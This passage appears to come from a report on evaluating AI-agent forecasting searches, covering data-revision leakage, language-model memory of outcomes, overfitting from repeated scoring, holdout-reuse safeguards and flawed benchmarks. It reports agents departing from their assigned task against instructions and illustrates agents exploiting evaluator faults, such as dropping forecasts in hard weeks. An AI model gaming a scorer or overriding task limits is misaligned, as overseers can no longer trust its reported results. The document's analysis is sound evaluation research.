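Economists have dealt with data revisions for decades. According to the Richmond Fed, annual revisions to US GDP sometimes go back several years, and every five years the Bureau of Economic Analysis also updates its methods and data sources. A GDP series downloaded today can therefore differ from the one forecasters had at the time. This can mislead investors. *Forecasting through the Rear-View Mirror*, a 2014 study of US government bonds, finds that data revisions account for a sizable share of the apparent power of macroeconomic data to predict bond returns.

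Shin's search for a way to combine GDP forecasts is a milder case. The evaluator gives the agent's script only earlier quarters, but the GDP figures for those quarters all come from a version of the data dated early 2018, so they can include revisions made after the forecast date. Shin later rebuilt the dataset with the 2026 version. Over the original period, the growth figures in the two versions differed by 0.08 percentage points on average and by 0.20 at most, which is small compared with typical forecast errors of well over one point.

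The two better rules kept their ranking after the rebuilding. The third rule went from 9% worse than the simple average on the later quarters to 4% better, though Shin considers neither difference distinguishable from zero. The best rule corrects each forecast by 80% of its most recent error. Its RMSE on the search quarters rose from 0.767 to 0.834 with the new data, in which gaps in the survey were also filled differently. Neither version shows how the rule would have performed in real time, when the latest GDP figure would have been an early estimate.

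### ERA's COVID-19 forecasts

Hospital data are revised faster than GDP data, which is a problem for the best-known result of ERA, Google's tree-search system. Aygün and colleagues describe the task as one of predicting from "lagged and noisy real-time data". For each forecasting period in the 2024–25 season, ERA searched for a new model and selected it by its score on the preceding six weeks. They called the resulting forecasts Google Retrospective. Each search excluded the weeks it had to forecast, but the admissions data for the entire season came from one download dated 1 May 2025, after late reports had arrived and hospitals had corrected many of the counts. The teams behind the CDC ensemble had worked with each week's figures as they first appeared.

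Google Retrospective's mean WIS was 25.9, 11% better than the ensemble's 29.1. Aygün and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section that they ignored "potential differences in data available at the date of forecast". Elsewhere they attribute the improvement to better prediction "rather than statistical artifacts".

Johannes Bracher, who led the paper that set out the WIS, and Sebastian Funk, an epidemic modeller, dispute this in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026). They obtained ERA's forecasts from its developers and compared the first published counts with the corrected ones. For the forecasts dated 28 December 2024, when holiday reporting was at its worst, Google Retrospective scored 49 and the ensemble 73. That date accounted for 28% of the total difference between the two. Bracher and Funk also picked out the nine combinations of state and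 week, out of 1,430, with the largest corrections to the latest count. In these nine cases, the ensemble had started from badly wrong numbers and averaged 189, against 88 for Google Retrospective. They account for 20% of the total difference, though they are only 0.6% of the cases.

They then sorted all the cases by how much the latest available count later changed, once in percent and once in admissions. Relative WIS is Google Retrospective's mean WIS divided by the ensemble's, so a value below 1 means ERA did better.

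| Change in percent | Share of cases | Relative WIS | Change in admissions | Share of cases | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 20% | 1.00 | Up to 1 | 27% | 1.01 |
| 1 to 5 | 21% | 0.92 | 1 to 5 | 21% | 0.95 |
| 5 to 10 | 20% | 0.95 | 5 to 10 | 13% | 0.99 |
| 10 to 25 | 22% | 0.90 | 10 to 25 | 20% | 0.91 |
| Over 25 | 18% | 0.69 | Over 25 | 19% | 0.81 |
| All cases | 100% | 0.89 | All cases | 100% | 0.89 |

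ERA had no advantage where the count hardly changed, but a 31% advantage where it changed by more than a quarter. Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains nearly all of ERA's gain.

### Do revisions explain the whole gain?

The middle rows make that conclusion less certain than the top and bottom rows suggest. In more than 60% of cases, the count changed by 1% to 25%, and ERA was 5 to 10% better in those cases. Without the most heavily revised group, ERA still leads by 7% when revisions are measured in percent and by 5% when they are measured in admissions. The rounded ratios imply that this group accounts for about half of the total gain by the first measure and about three quarters by the second. Revisions could therefore explain ERA's whole lead only if the smaller ones mattered too.

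Even small revisions could have mattered, because forecasts amplify errors in the latest count. Suppose admissions are steady at 100 a week but the latest count first appears as 95. A program that extends the recent trend would project a fall of 5% a week and forecast 77 for four weeks later, which is 23% too low. The grouping is also based only on the latest count, although counts for earlier weeks can change as well. The even result in the top row may also overstate ERA's performance. The hub's teams could not know which counts would be revised, so they had reason to widen their intervals every week, whereas ERA's programs ran on counts that were mostly final.

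The table also suggests that revisions were not the only cause of ERA's lead. If they were, the lead should have grown with the size of the revision, but it was larger where the count changed by 1 to 5% than where it changed by 5 to 10%. This could be chance, since each group has only 200 to 400 cases, forecasts for the same week tend to miss together, and Bracher and Funk give no margins of error. The groups also differ in more than the size of the revision. A change of at most one admission is most likely in a small state or a quiet week, and heavy revisions cluster around holidays. ERA might have done better in weeks that were hard to forecast for reasons unrelated to revisions.

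Rerunning ERA on the data as they stood each week would show whether it beat the ensemble, but Bracher and Funk only re-scored the existing forecasts. The rerun would have to include the searches, because ERA also chose its programs by their scores on corrected data, which favours programs that give more weight to the latest count than a live forecaster should. On the present evidence, revisions account for most of ERA's 11% advantage, and possibly all of it, so the result doesn't show that ERA beat the ensemble in 2024–25. It does suggest that ERA roughly matched the ensemble where revisions were negligible, which Bracher and Funk call impressive.

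Aygün and colleagues also claim that ERA produced 14 models that did better than the ensemble in the same season. That comparison covers only three forecast dates in April 2025. On those dates, the best of the 14 models scored 11.63, the ensemble scored 12.85 and Google Retrospective scored 14.39, where lower is better. Bracher and Funk did not re-analyse the 14 models, which used the same downloaded data.

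Bracher and Funk promised to link to any reply that ERA's developers posted, and the August 2026 version of their manuscript has no such link. They stress that they are criticizing the test and not the method, since an updated version of ERA later did well in live forecasting, where data revisions cannot leak into the forecasts.

### What language models remember

Corrections to data can be found by comparing two versions of a file, but a language model's memory of the test period is much harder to inspect. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) provides the most direct measurements. The models it studied answer yes-or-no questions about events and do not write forecasting programs as agents do, but in both cases the leak occurs because the model has trained on text that was written after the supposed forecast date and describes the outcome.

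Even a faint memory has a large effect on the score. Zhang and Stadie assume that memory pulls the model's honest forecast some fraction $w$ of the way towards the outcome. Their score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Pulling the forecast by $w$ leaves $(1-w)^2$ of the honest error, so memory removes a share of

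$$1-(1-w)^2 = w(2-w)$$

If a model would have forecast 0.3 without knowing the outcome, and the event happened, its squared error is 0.49. If remembering the outcome moves the forecast halfway to 1, to 0.65, the error falls to 0.12. That is three quarters of the reduction the model would get by forecasting 1.

To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that news-style reports about 988 forecasting questions gave the outcomes in one copy's text and omitted them in the other's. They randomly chose how many reports to include for each question, from 0 to 64. With no reports, the copies performed the same. One report with the outcome lowered the error by about 0.01, 16 reports by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 reports, the error fell by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth, so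 remembering outcomes helped most on the questions that were hardest to forecast without them. In hospital admissions data, the equivalent would be waves that nobody expected.

Released models are harder to assess because nobody outside the company has a copy trained without the answers. The usual check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is misleading. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions. Scores can therefore fall over time even without memorization, because a model's most recent information becomes outdated. They prove that past scores alone can't separate this decline from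 the effect of memorization, however many questions one collects.

A comparison with something known to be free of future information can separate legitimate knowledge from memory of outcomes. One option is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at a model's training cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memory of outcomes stops there. Zhang and Stadie tested GPT-5.5, whose cutoff is December 2025, by comparing its answers with forecasts that two other OpenAI models had made before the outcomes existed. They found a jump of 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). When they compared it with other companies' models instead, the jump was 0.034 and not significant. Three other models showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs in that comparison.

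Finding no jump is weak evidence that a model has no information from the future. The smallest effects these comparisons could reliably detect were between 0.05 and 0.11, depending on the model, so they would probably have missed the benefit of sixteen planted reports. The GPT-5.5 comparison also had only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff.

### Why a clean folder is not enough

Shin kept the holdout data for 2017 to 2025 out of the agent's folder. An agent with internet access could in principle still have downloaded the same figures, so Shin recommends turning off the connection or restricting which files the agent can reach.

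None of this removes what the language model learned in training. Shin ran the searches in 2026, and the training data of a model from that date very probably covered the collapse of 2020, the recovery and the inflation that followed. A rule that the model writes "using only data up to 2016" may therefore still be suited to the years after 2016. Shin acknowledges this in the paper and calls the holdout a guardrail rather than proof.

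How much an agent gains this way is unclear. Zhang and Stadie's figures don't apply directly, because a model answering a question can state an outcome it remembers, while an agent has to put what it remembers into a program that produces hundreds of numbers. Few models are likely to recall Ohio's admissions in a given week, and any rule tied to a particular date is visible in the script. A more likely problem is that the agent remembers which methods worked. If it has read that one type of model did best in the 2024–25 season, it will try that type early, and a test on the same season will seem to confirm its judgement. Excluding the quarters of 2020, as Shin also does, removes the most famous outcome but doesn't prevent this kind of hindsight.

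### Forecasting models trained on the benchmark

The program that an agent writes can also contain information about the test data if it calls a pretrained time-series model, like several of ERA's rivals on the GIFT-Eval benchmark. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes two ways this information reaches such models. Developers can train and test on the same public datasets, or the training data can include a different series from the same period that moved with the test series because both were affected by something like the COVID-19 pandemic.

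Overlap between related series is easy to miss because a search for duplicate files would not find it. *TS-Arena* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on weather records and tested on solar power from the same region and period. Although the test series is absent from the training data, the model has in effect seen which days were sunny.

Benchmark organisers mostly depend on developers to report overlaps between training and test data. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for such models, requires these reports and notes that GIFT-Eval also relies on them. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, a 2026 review, points out that developers do not always disclose their training data in full, so outsiders often can't verify that a result is free of overlap. It still advises trying a pretrained model before building a new one, because the leading ones often beat carefully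 tuned statistical methods. That is reasonable advice for someone who will check the forecasts against new data. The danger for an agent is that the evaluator will pick a pretrained model that has seen the test series over programs that have not.

### Remedies and their limits

For revised figures, the remedy is vintage data, the figures exactly as they stood on each forecast date. ALFRED, an archive run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, keeps such versions for many economic series. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, describes a loader, the part of a program that fetches data, built on this archive. Each value has a start date and an end date for the period in which it was the current figure. An invented entry for the number of jobs added in January might look like this:

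| Jobs added in January | Current from | Current until |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 6 February | 5 March |
| 165,000 | 6 March | 4 February of the next year |
| 120,000 | 5 February of the next year | Today |

If the forecast date is 20 March, the loader returns 165,000. It uses the end date to find the right row but doesn't pass it to the model, because an end date in the future would reveal when the next revision is due. The loader also rebuilds each training example as of that example's own date. It rescales the example using only the history available then and fills gaps only from earlier values. This prevents both the leak from revisions and the coding errors described above.

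Ahmed has tested the software only on artificial data, so the design shows how to enforce dates but not how much difference doing so makes in practice. It includes a useful diagnostic that runs the same model twice, once on the figures available at the time and once with later revisions in their place, keeping everything else unchanged. The gap between the two scores measures the advantage from revised inputs. Running this diagnostic on ERA's COVID-19 programs would give a much firmer answer than sorting the old forecasts into groups.

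The oldest version of a series in ALFRED may not be the first one published, since some series entered the archive after years of revisions. For epidemic data, Bracher and Funk point to systems that store past snapshots and to new software that freezes them for scoring, but find that retrospective studies regularly fail to reconstruct what was available at the time. Researchers who use vintage data must also choose which version counts as the outcome. Ahmed scores forecasts separately against the first published figure and the one in force 180 days later, and the two scores may rank models differently.

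A loader can enforce dates only if the agent has no other way to get data. The evaluator should therefore run the loader itself and give the script a finished table, as Shin's evaluator does, instead of giving it the whole file with instructions not to look ahead. The evaluator can test this setup by replacing every value after the forecast date with random numbers and running the script again, which should produce an identical forecast. This check catches rescaling over the whole series and backward filling. It can't detect revisions, because revised values are dated before the forecast, or information that a language model or a pretrained forecasting model learned in training.

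To keep a model from using remembered outcomes, developers can restrict the final test to the period after its training cutoff, but the resulting tests are short. For a model with a cutoff in December 2025, a test run in October 2026 covers at most three quarterly GDP figures and no complete influenza season. Companies also state cutoffs only approximately. Zhang and Stadie had to work with cutoffs given to the month, and for one model only to the year. Using an older language model allows a longer test period, but the agent is then probably worse at writing programs, so the test no longer measures the agent that someone would use.

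A later test period may not be enough to evaluate pretrained time-series models. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) argues that familiarity from pretraining remains even when the test data is free of contamination. For example, a model trained on ten years of a city's electricity use is well placed to forecast the eleventh. That advantage is fair if the task is to forecast that city, but the score is then weak evidence of how well the model would forecast a series it hasn't seen.

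Organisers can also keep the outcomes secret and score submissions themselves. According to fev-bench, they then have to limit how often each team submits, and researchers can't see which series their models fail on. Secrecy doesn't help if the data come from a public source that the language model has already read. TS-Arena instead has models forecast values that don't exist yet, which rules out every leak described here but can take months.

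## How repeated testing produces winners by chance

Even without leakage, a test can overrate the model that an agent reports, because the best of many attempts tends to be one that happens to suit the weeks or quarters in the search sample.

### The best of 200 useless candidates

Suppose an agent writes 200 forecasting models, none of them better or worse than the baseline. On a search sample of limited length, each will still appear a few percent better or worse by chance. If this noise has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, each model has about a 5% chance of showing a gain of 5% or more. Among 200 independent models, at least one will almost certainly show such a gain, and the best will show about 8% on average, even though its average gain on new data is zero.

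For $N$ useless candidates with normally distributed noise, the average gain of the best is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_N$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise, $\rho$ is the correlation between any two candidates' scores, and $e_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution (about 2.75 for 200 draws). The correlation matters because an agent's candidates usually share most of their code and so miss in the same weeks. At a correlation of 0.8, most of the luck moves all 200 scores up or down together, which gives no candidate an edge over the others. The apparent gain of the best then falls to about 3.7%.

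| Candidates | Gain of the best if independent | Gain of the best at a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 9.7% | 4.3% |

The first ten independent candidates produce more than half of the false gain that 200 produce, and going from 200 to 1,000 adds only 1.5 points. A longer record would help more than testing fewer candidates, but halving the noise takes four times as many independent forecasts, and the number of past quarters is fixed.

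Searching can still find a good model, even though the winning score overstates how good it is. If the candidates' true gains also vary, with a standard deviation of 3 points around zero, the best of 200 independent candidates shows a gain of almost 12%, and about half of it is real.

Human forecasters have the same problem. In the survey of 23 GDP forecasters that Shin used, the most accurate individual up to 2016 had an RMSE 6.7% below that of the simple average. From 2017 to 2025, the same forecaster did 0.5% worse than the average. This is what one would expect if the earlier lead had been mostly luck, although the economy also changed in those years.

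### When each attempt responds to earlier scores

The formula assumes that the agent wrote all its candidates before it saw any scores. In an agent loop, each score gives the agent a little information about chance patterns in the search sample, which it can exploit in the next script.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives an extreme example from machine-learning competitions, in which entrants submit answers to a hidden test and see their scores. An entrant who knows nothing about the problem submits lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that got more than half right, and then submits their majority vote on each question. Each of these lists matches the hidden answers slightly more than half the time, and the vote combines these small advantages into a higher score.

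Blum and Hardt simulated this with 4,000 hidden answers. On a test of that size, the best of 200 random lists should get about 52% right, and the majority vote about 55%. With 1,000 lists, the best list still gets less than 53%, but the vote gets about 61%. The vote does no better than chance on questions outside the test.

An agent can do something similar by accident when it blends earlier attempts that scored well or adjusts a setting until the score stops improving. The final rule from Shin's first search divides each forecaster's weight by that forecaster's recent error raised to the 14th power. The agent chose 14 after trying powers from 2 to 20. The rule then usually takes the 44th percentile of the weighted forecasts, and there is no obvious economic reason for either the 14 or the 44.

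In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often automated improvement loops accept a change that doesn't help. They had a small language model propose up to eight changes per round to a classification program for 200 rounds, reusing the same evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples throughout. They checked the accepted changes on 50,000 separate examples. Under some of the acceptance rules they compared, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. Most forecasting problems offer far fewer independent observations than this study used.

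Reusing validation data often does less harm than worst-case theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) starts from the observation that machine-learning benchmarks often stay useful after years of heavy reuse. In the same study, however, agents that could see individual validation examples and were told to maximize the validation score found strategies that did not reproduce without access to those examples. In an agent loop, then, correlation between candidates reduces the false gain, while adaptation to the validation data increases it, and no simple formula gives the net effect.

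### White's reality check

Econometricians faced this problem long before language models existed. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, proposed a test of whether the best model from a search beats a benchmark by more than luck would explain. It works as follows:

1. For each model and each forecast date, subtract the model's loss from the benchmark's. Average the differences over all dates and note the largest average among the models.
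2. Build an artificial record by drawing blocks of consecutive dates at random from the real one, using the same dates for every model. The blocks preserve most of the dependence between neighbouring dates.
3. Compute each model's average on the artificial record and subtract its average on the real one, which removes any real advantage. Note the largest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of artificial records whose largest result exceeds the one from step 1.

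White tried his reality check on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index, with 758 forecasts from 1991 to 1994. The candidates were all 3,654 models that use three out of 29 technical indicators. The best one predicted the direction of the market correctly on 54.7% of days, against 50.8% for a benchmark based on average past returns. Its p-value was 0.0036 when it was tested as if it had been the only model, which most researchers would take as strong evidence. The p-value rose to 0.204 under the reality check, which accounts for the search across all the candidates.

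The usual quick correction multiplies the p-value by the number of models, and here it would have given the maximum of 1. White's test is less severe because it accounts for how similar the models are. Searching through many near-copies of one model therefore raises the p-value only a little.

For a fixed, finite list of models, the test's p-value is guaranteed to become accurate as the record grows. The test allows for dependence between nearby dates, so it suits forecasting better than the methods for independent data described below. But it assumes that the data's statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and neither epidemics nor the economy of 2020 fits that assumption. The p-value may also be inaccurate on a record of only 65 quarters.

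Testing an agent's scripts as a fixed list creates a further problem, because the agent would have seen different scores and written different scripts if the record had been slightly different. Resampling only the forecasts from the scripts it did write ignores this, so the p-value is probably too low. A fuller test would rerun the whole search on each artificial record. With 200 attempts per search and 500 records, that would take 100,000 attempts.

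Even White's ordinary reality check requires the forecasts from every attempt, including the discarded ones. Shin's published archive has the logs and the final code, but the logs contain only one RMSE per attempt, not the 65 errors used to calculate it. An outsider therefore can't run the test on the 661 attempts.

### Limiting what the agent learns from the scores

Another approach is to make each score reveal less about the holdout. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets an analyst consult a holdout many times while using the training data freely. For each candidate, the algorithm compares its average scores on the training data and the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold,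 it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it returns no more scores.

With high probability, every answer up to that point is close to the candidate's true average score, even if the analyst used earlier answers to choose each candidate. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them overfit the training data.

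Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, is simpler. It announces a new score only if a candidate beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the entrant never learns whether the candidate narrowly missed or failed badly. With $n$ observations and $k$ attempts, the announced score stays within an error of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the best candidate's true score. If the organisers simply publish every score, the error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new candidate and the best so far. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the competition's own leaderboard, which had overfitted little in the first place.

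Both guarantees require independent observations from one unchanging distribution, and forecasting data break these assumptions. Shin's target is year-on-year GDP growth, and the figures for neighbouring quarters share three of their four quarters, so a rule that does well in one quarter will often do well in the next. If the correlation between neighbouring quarters were 0.5 and halved with each further quarter, 36 quarters would contain about as much information as 12 independent ones. The guarantees also cover only new data of the same kind, so they would not cover a pandemic for a model developed on data from 2000 to 2016. They also require scores with a fixed upper limit, which squared forecast errors do not have.

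Even with independent data, the samples would be far too small. To check 200 candidates to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% certainty and a budget of one, the theorem of Dwork and colleagues requires about 1.5 million observations. The constants in such proofs are very conservative, so the algorithm may work with far fewer, but the guarantee would no longer apply. For 65 quarters and 200 attempts, the Ladder's error bound exceeds 0.5 on the same scale even before constants are included. Parallel searches increase the data required, since *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data the Ladder needs grow in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds.

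Sun and colleagues designed their method, REUSE, for agent loops. It tells the agent only whether a change was accepted, and it requires stronger evidence as the search goes on, to account for every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. In their experiment, none of the changes it accepted was false, and its final programs were within 0.04 percentage points of the best competing method. The strict standard therefore barely reduced performance, but the evaluation sets had thousands of examples.

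On Shin's 65 quarters, the same rule would soon have blocked all further changes. With one candidate per round and a 5% error rate, it would require a p-value below $10^{-24}$ at attempt 200 if ten changes had already been accepted. Even a script that forecast more accurately than its predecessor in all 65 quarters would fail, with a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-20}$. Shin's agents accepted at least 42 changes in each search.

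The Ladder still suggests two simple changes to a keep-or-discard loop. The loop currently works like a Ladder that accepts any improvement, however small, and shows the agent every score. The evaluator could instead require a minimum improvement and report a failed attempt only as "no improvement", without a number. The agent could then no longer use near misses as a guide, so it would probably search more slowly.

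### Shin's three searches on new data

Shin instead let the agents see every score, then tested the results on 36 held-out quarters from 2017 to 2025. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) calls this approach "certify-after-search", as opposed to "constrain-during-search". The table gives each method's RMSE divided by that of the simple average, so a value below 1 means the method was more accurate than the average. The p-value is the probability of seeing an advantage at least this large if the method had no real advantage.

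| Method | Attempts | Search sample | Holdout | p-value | Holdout without 2020 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.177 | 0.861 | 0.234 |
| Search 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.127 | 0.739 | 0.108 |
| Search 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 0.852 | 1.165 | 0.755 |
| Best average of up to six forecasters | – | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.347 |
| peLASSO with settings chosen in hindsight | – | 0.930 | 1.065 | 0.880 | 1.214 | 0.885 |

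All three agent-written rules did worse relative to the average on the holdout than on the search sample, which is what selection by chance would produce. The first two kept just under 40% of their gain, and the third lost all of it. The two human-designed methods from Diebold and Shin's 2019 paper also did worse by this measure. One of them, peLASSO, was 6.5% worse than the average on the holdout when run with the same settings as on the search sample.

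The p-values are weak evidence either way. None is below the conventional 0.05, and if three independent rules were all useless, there would still be about a one in three chance that the best of them would have a p-value of 0.127 or lower. The rules could still be useful, because a real advantage could easily fail to reach significance with 36 quarters of data and errors that persist from one quarter to the next. Shin advises reading the p-values as descriptive only.

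The holdout is also less informative than its 36 quarters suggest, because the four quarters of 2020 account for 87% of the simple average's total squared error. The full comparison therefore mostly measures how accurately each rule forecast that year. Without 2020, Search 2's lead grows to 26%, which is encouraging, but only 32 quarters remain.

Shin's tests of simpler versions of each rule provide better evidence. Search 2's rule corrects each forecast for the latest error. Without that correction, the rule beats the simple average by 13% on the search sample but by only 1% on the holdout. The rest of what the agent built in that search, including an elaborate choice of forecasters and time windows, therefore added almost nothing on new data. A gain from one simple component with a plausible explanation is easier to believe than one that depends on a dozen tuned constants.

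In Search 3, the final blend of methods improved the score on the search sample by about 7% but worsened it on the holdout. Two versions without the blend were 0.5% and 2.0% worse than the simple average on the holdout, while the version with it was 8.9% worse.

### What the log showed

Shin had told the agents not to combine peLASSO with other methods. Shin had also told them to continue until the budget ran out and, if they had no ideas left, to try "combining previous near-misses". An agent could follow all these instructions by combining different ways of tuning peLASSO. But it had perhaps a hundred attempts left to improve its score, and the scoring didn't penalize breaking the ban.

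The agents began with the assigned task and left it when the gains became harder to find. Search 1 moved to choosing forecasters by how consistently a statistical method selected them and weighting them by recent accuracy. Search 2 moved to ranking forecasters and correcting for recent errors. Search 3 stayed close to peLASSO for over a hundred attempts, and the log shows how its RMSE fell:

| Attempt | RMSE | What the agent had done |
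|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.504 | Started from the simple average |
| 45 | 1.384 | Given each forecaster a separate penalty |
| 113 | 1.320 | Averaged over several good settings |
| 138 | 1.253 | Blended in 20% of another method |
| 201 | 1.216 | Changed the blend and its tuning |

The instructions gave 1.42 to 1.48 as a realistic target and about 1.40 as the score for peLASSO with settings chosen in hindsight. A score well below 1.40 was a hint that the agent might be doing something else, but not proof, because a rule that changes its settings every quarter could in principle beat the best fixed settings.

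Shin could also answer his original question from the log and the holdout. Of the simpler versions he tested, those closest to plain peLASSO tuning were 0.5% to 2.7% worse than the simple average on the holdout. The agents got both their best and worst results by departing from the task, which itself seems to have had no good solution. Someone who saw only the three final scores would have concluded that the agents had solved the task.

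Even with a complete log, people can disagree about what counts as drift. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Shin wrote that two of the three searches had gone beyond the task, although the third had also added another method to peLASSO. The agent also writes the log, including the one-line descriptions, so it would be safer for the evaluator to record every run, along with the code and the individual forecast errors. Those records would also provide the data needed for White's test.

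### Scoring the holdout once

Readers can see from a log how many attempts preceded a result and what they were, but the log doesn't correct the score. A holdout scored once gives an estimate that doesn't depend on the number of attempts, because the agent couldn't fit its rules to quarters it had never seen, except through anything the language model remembered from its training. The researcher needs to correct only for the number of final rules scored on the holdout, which was three in Shin's case.

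The holdout does not reveal a flaw that it shares with the search. Search 2's correction uses the error from the quarter just before the one it forecasts, and Shin's evaluator treats all earlier quarters as known. But statistical agencies publish GDP weeks after a quarter ends, and someone forecasting several quarters ahead would not have that error yet. If the survey forecasts were made that far ahead, some or all of the correction's gain comes from information nobody had at the time, and its holdout score would be inflated in the same way.

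Reusing the holdout removes its main benefit. Suppose a researcher tests ten useless finalists from the invented search above on a holdout a little over half as long as the search sample. Because the holdout is shorter, the noise in each score rises from 3 to about 4 percentage points, and the best of ten independent finalists shows a gain of about 6%. Ten tests on the short holdout inflate the best score almost as much as 200 attempts on the longer search sample. If the researcher also sends the agent back to revise the losers, the holdout becomes, as Shin puts it, "part of the search process itself".

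This can happen across projects even when each researcher follows the rules. Anyone who now adopts Search 2's rule because it did best from 2017 to 2025 has used those quarters to select it, and a later agent may start from the published result. The next search on euro area GDP will therefore need a new holdout, which can grow by only four quarters a year.

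## Faulty evaluators and agents that exploit them

An evaluator is a program and can have bugs. It may match forecasts to the wrong week, skip forecasts it can't read, or treat figures as known before they were published. Such faults are accidental and exist before any agent starts work. An agent exploits the evaluator when it uses a fault or loophole in the scoring to raise its score without forecasting any better.

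Shin's evaluator, for example, may have used GDP figures before they were published. If so, the agent's best rule benefited from that fault, even though the agent had not altered the evaluator.

### Why a search finds the faults

Suppose an evaluator for forecasts of weekly hospital admissions computes the RMSE of the forecasts it receives and ignores missing ones. A model misses by 10 admissions in each of 180 ordinary weeks and by 50 in each of 20 holiday weeks, so its RMSE is 18.4. The agent then adds a seemingly prudent line that returns no forecast when the latest count looks unreliable. If this happens in exactly the 20 holiday weeks, the RMSE falls by 46% to 10, even though the remaining forecasts are unchanged.

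Legitimate changes to a well-developed model rarely improve its score by more than a few percent. If only 1 in 100 of an agent's changes hit such a fault by accident, a search of 200 attempts would have an 87% chance of hitting it at least once, and a keep-or-discard loop would keep the result. Any later change that restored the missing forecasts would appear to make the model much worse, so the loop would discard it. Tree searches have a similar problem. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), which describes a search system called Vesper, warns that one program with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent so often that its flawed strategy spreads through the whole population.

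An agent can exploit a faulty evaluator without intending to cheat. But a language model can find a fault faster than it would by chance, because it can often read the evaluator's code and can see in the log which changes raised the score. Telling an agent not to cheat can at best prevent the exploits it recognises as cheating.

### How often benchmarks prove faulty

The best evidence on how often automatic scoring goes wrong comes from coding and mathematics, not from forecasting. Three 2026 audits examined benchmarks that AI companies had used to compare their best models.

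SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit by the company's engineers of the problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July, when it published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The third benchmark, FrontierMath, contains very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs it with funding from OpenAI, released a corrected version in June, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

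| Benchmark | Problems reviewed | Reviewers | Problems with serious faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, all often failed by o3 | At least six engineers per problem | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731, all flagged by an automatic filter | AI agents, with a researcher's final judgement | 200, or 27.4% of the 731 |
| SWE-bench Pro | The same 286 | Five engineers per problem | 249, or 34.1% of the 731 |
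| FrontierMath | The original set of 350 | AI-assisted review, then people | 42% of the set |

OpenAI examined only problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for all of SWE-bench Verified. That share is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full set. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since its own model had failed these problems. However, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the institute's own tests, also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

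Before releasing SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI paid software engineers to filter out bad problems. Three engineers checked each problem, but these faults remained. Most were tests with requirements that the problem description didn't mention. In one case, the tests required a function name that the description never gave, so a correct solution failed if it used another name.

Faults of this kind lower some models' scores more than others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning showed that it remembered the required detail from the software's release notes. The test rejected honest solutions, which gave an advantage to a model with leaked knowledge. Some tests in SWE-bench Pro were also too lax and accepted incomplete solutions. The best models passed 80.3% of the benchmark's public tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of those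 tasks are broken, so the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in FrontierMath and removed 12. Scores then rose across the board, but the models ranked in much the same order as before, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The stable ranking is reassuring for comparing models, but less so for an agent loop, where the agent can change a program until it benefits from a particular fault.

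The error rates in the table don't apply to forecasting. People wrote or selected a separate test or answer for every problem in these benchmarks, whereas a forecasting evaluator applies one formula to many observations. This leaves fewer places for mistakes, but a single mistake can affect every score.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

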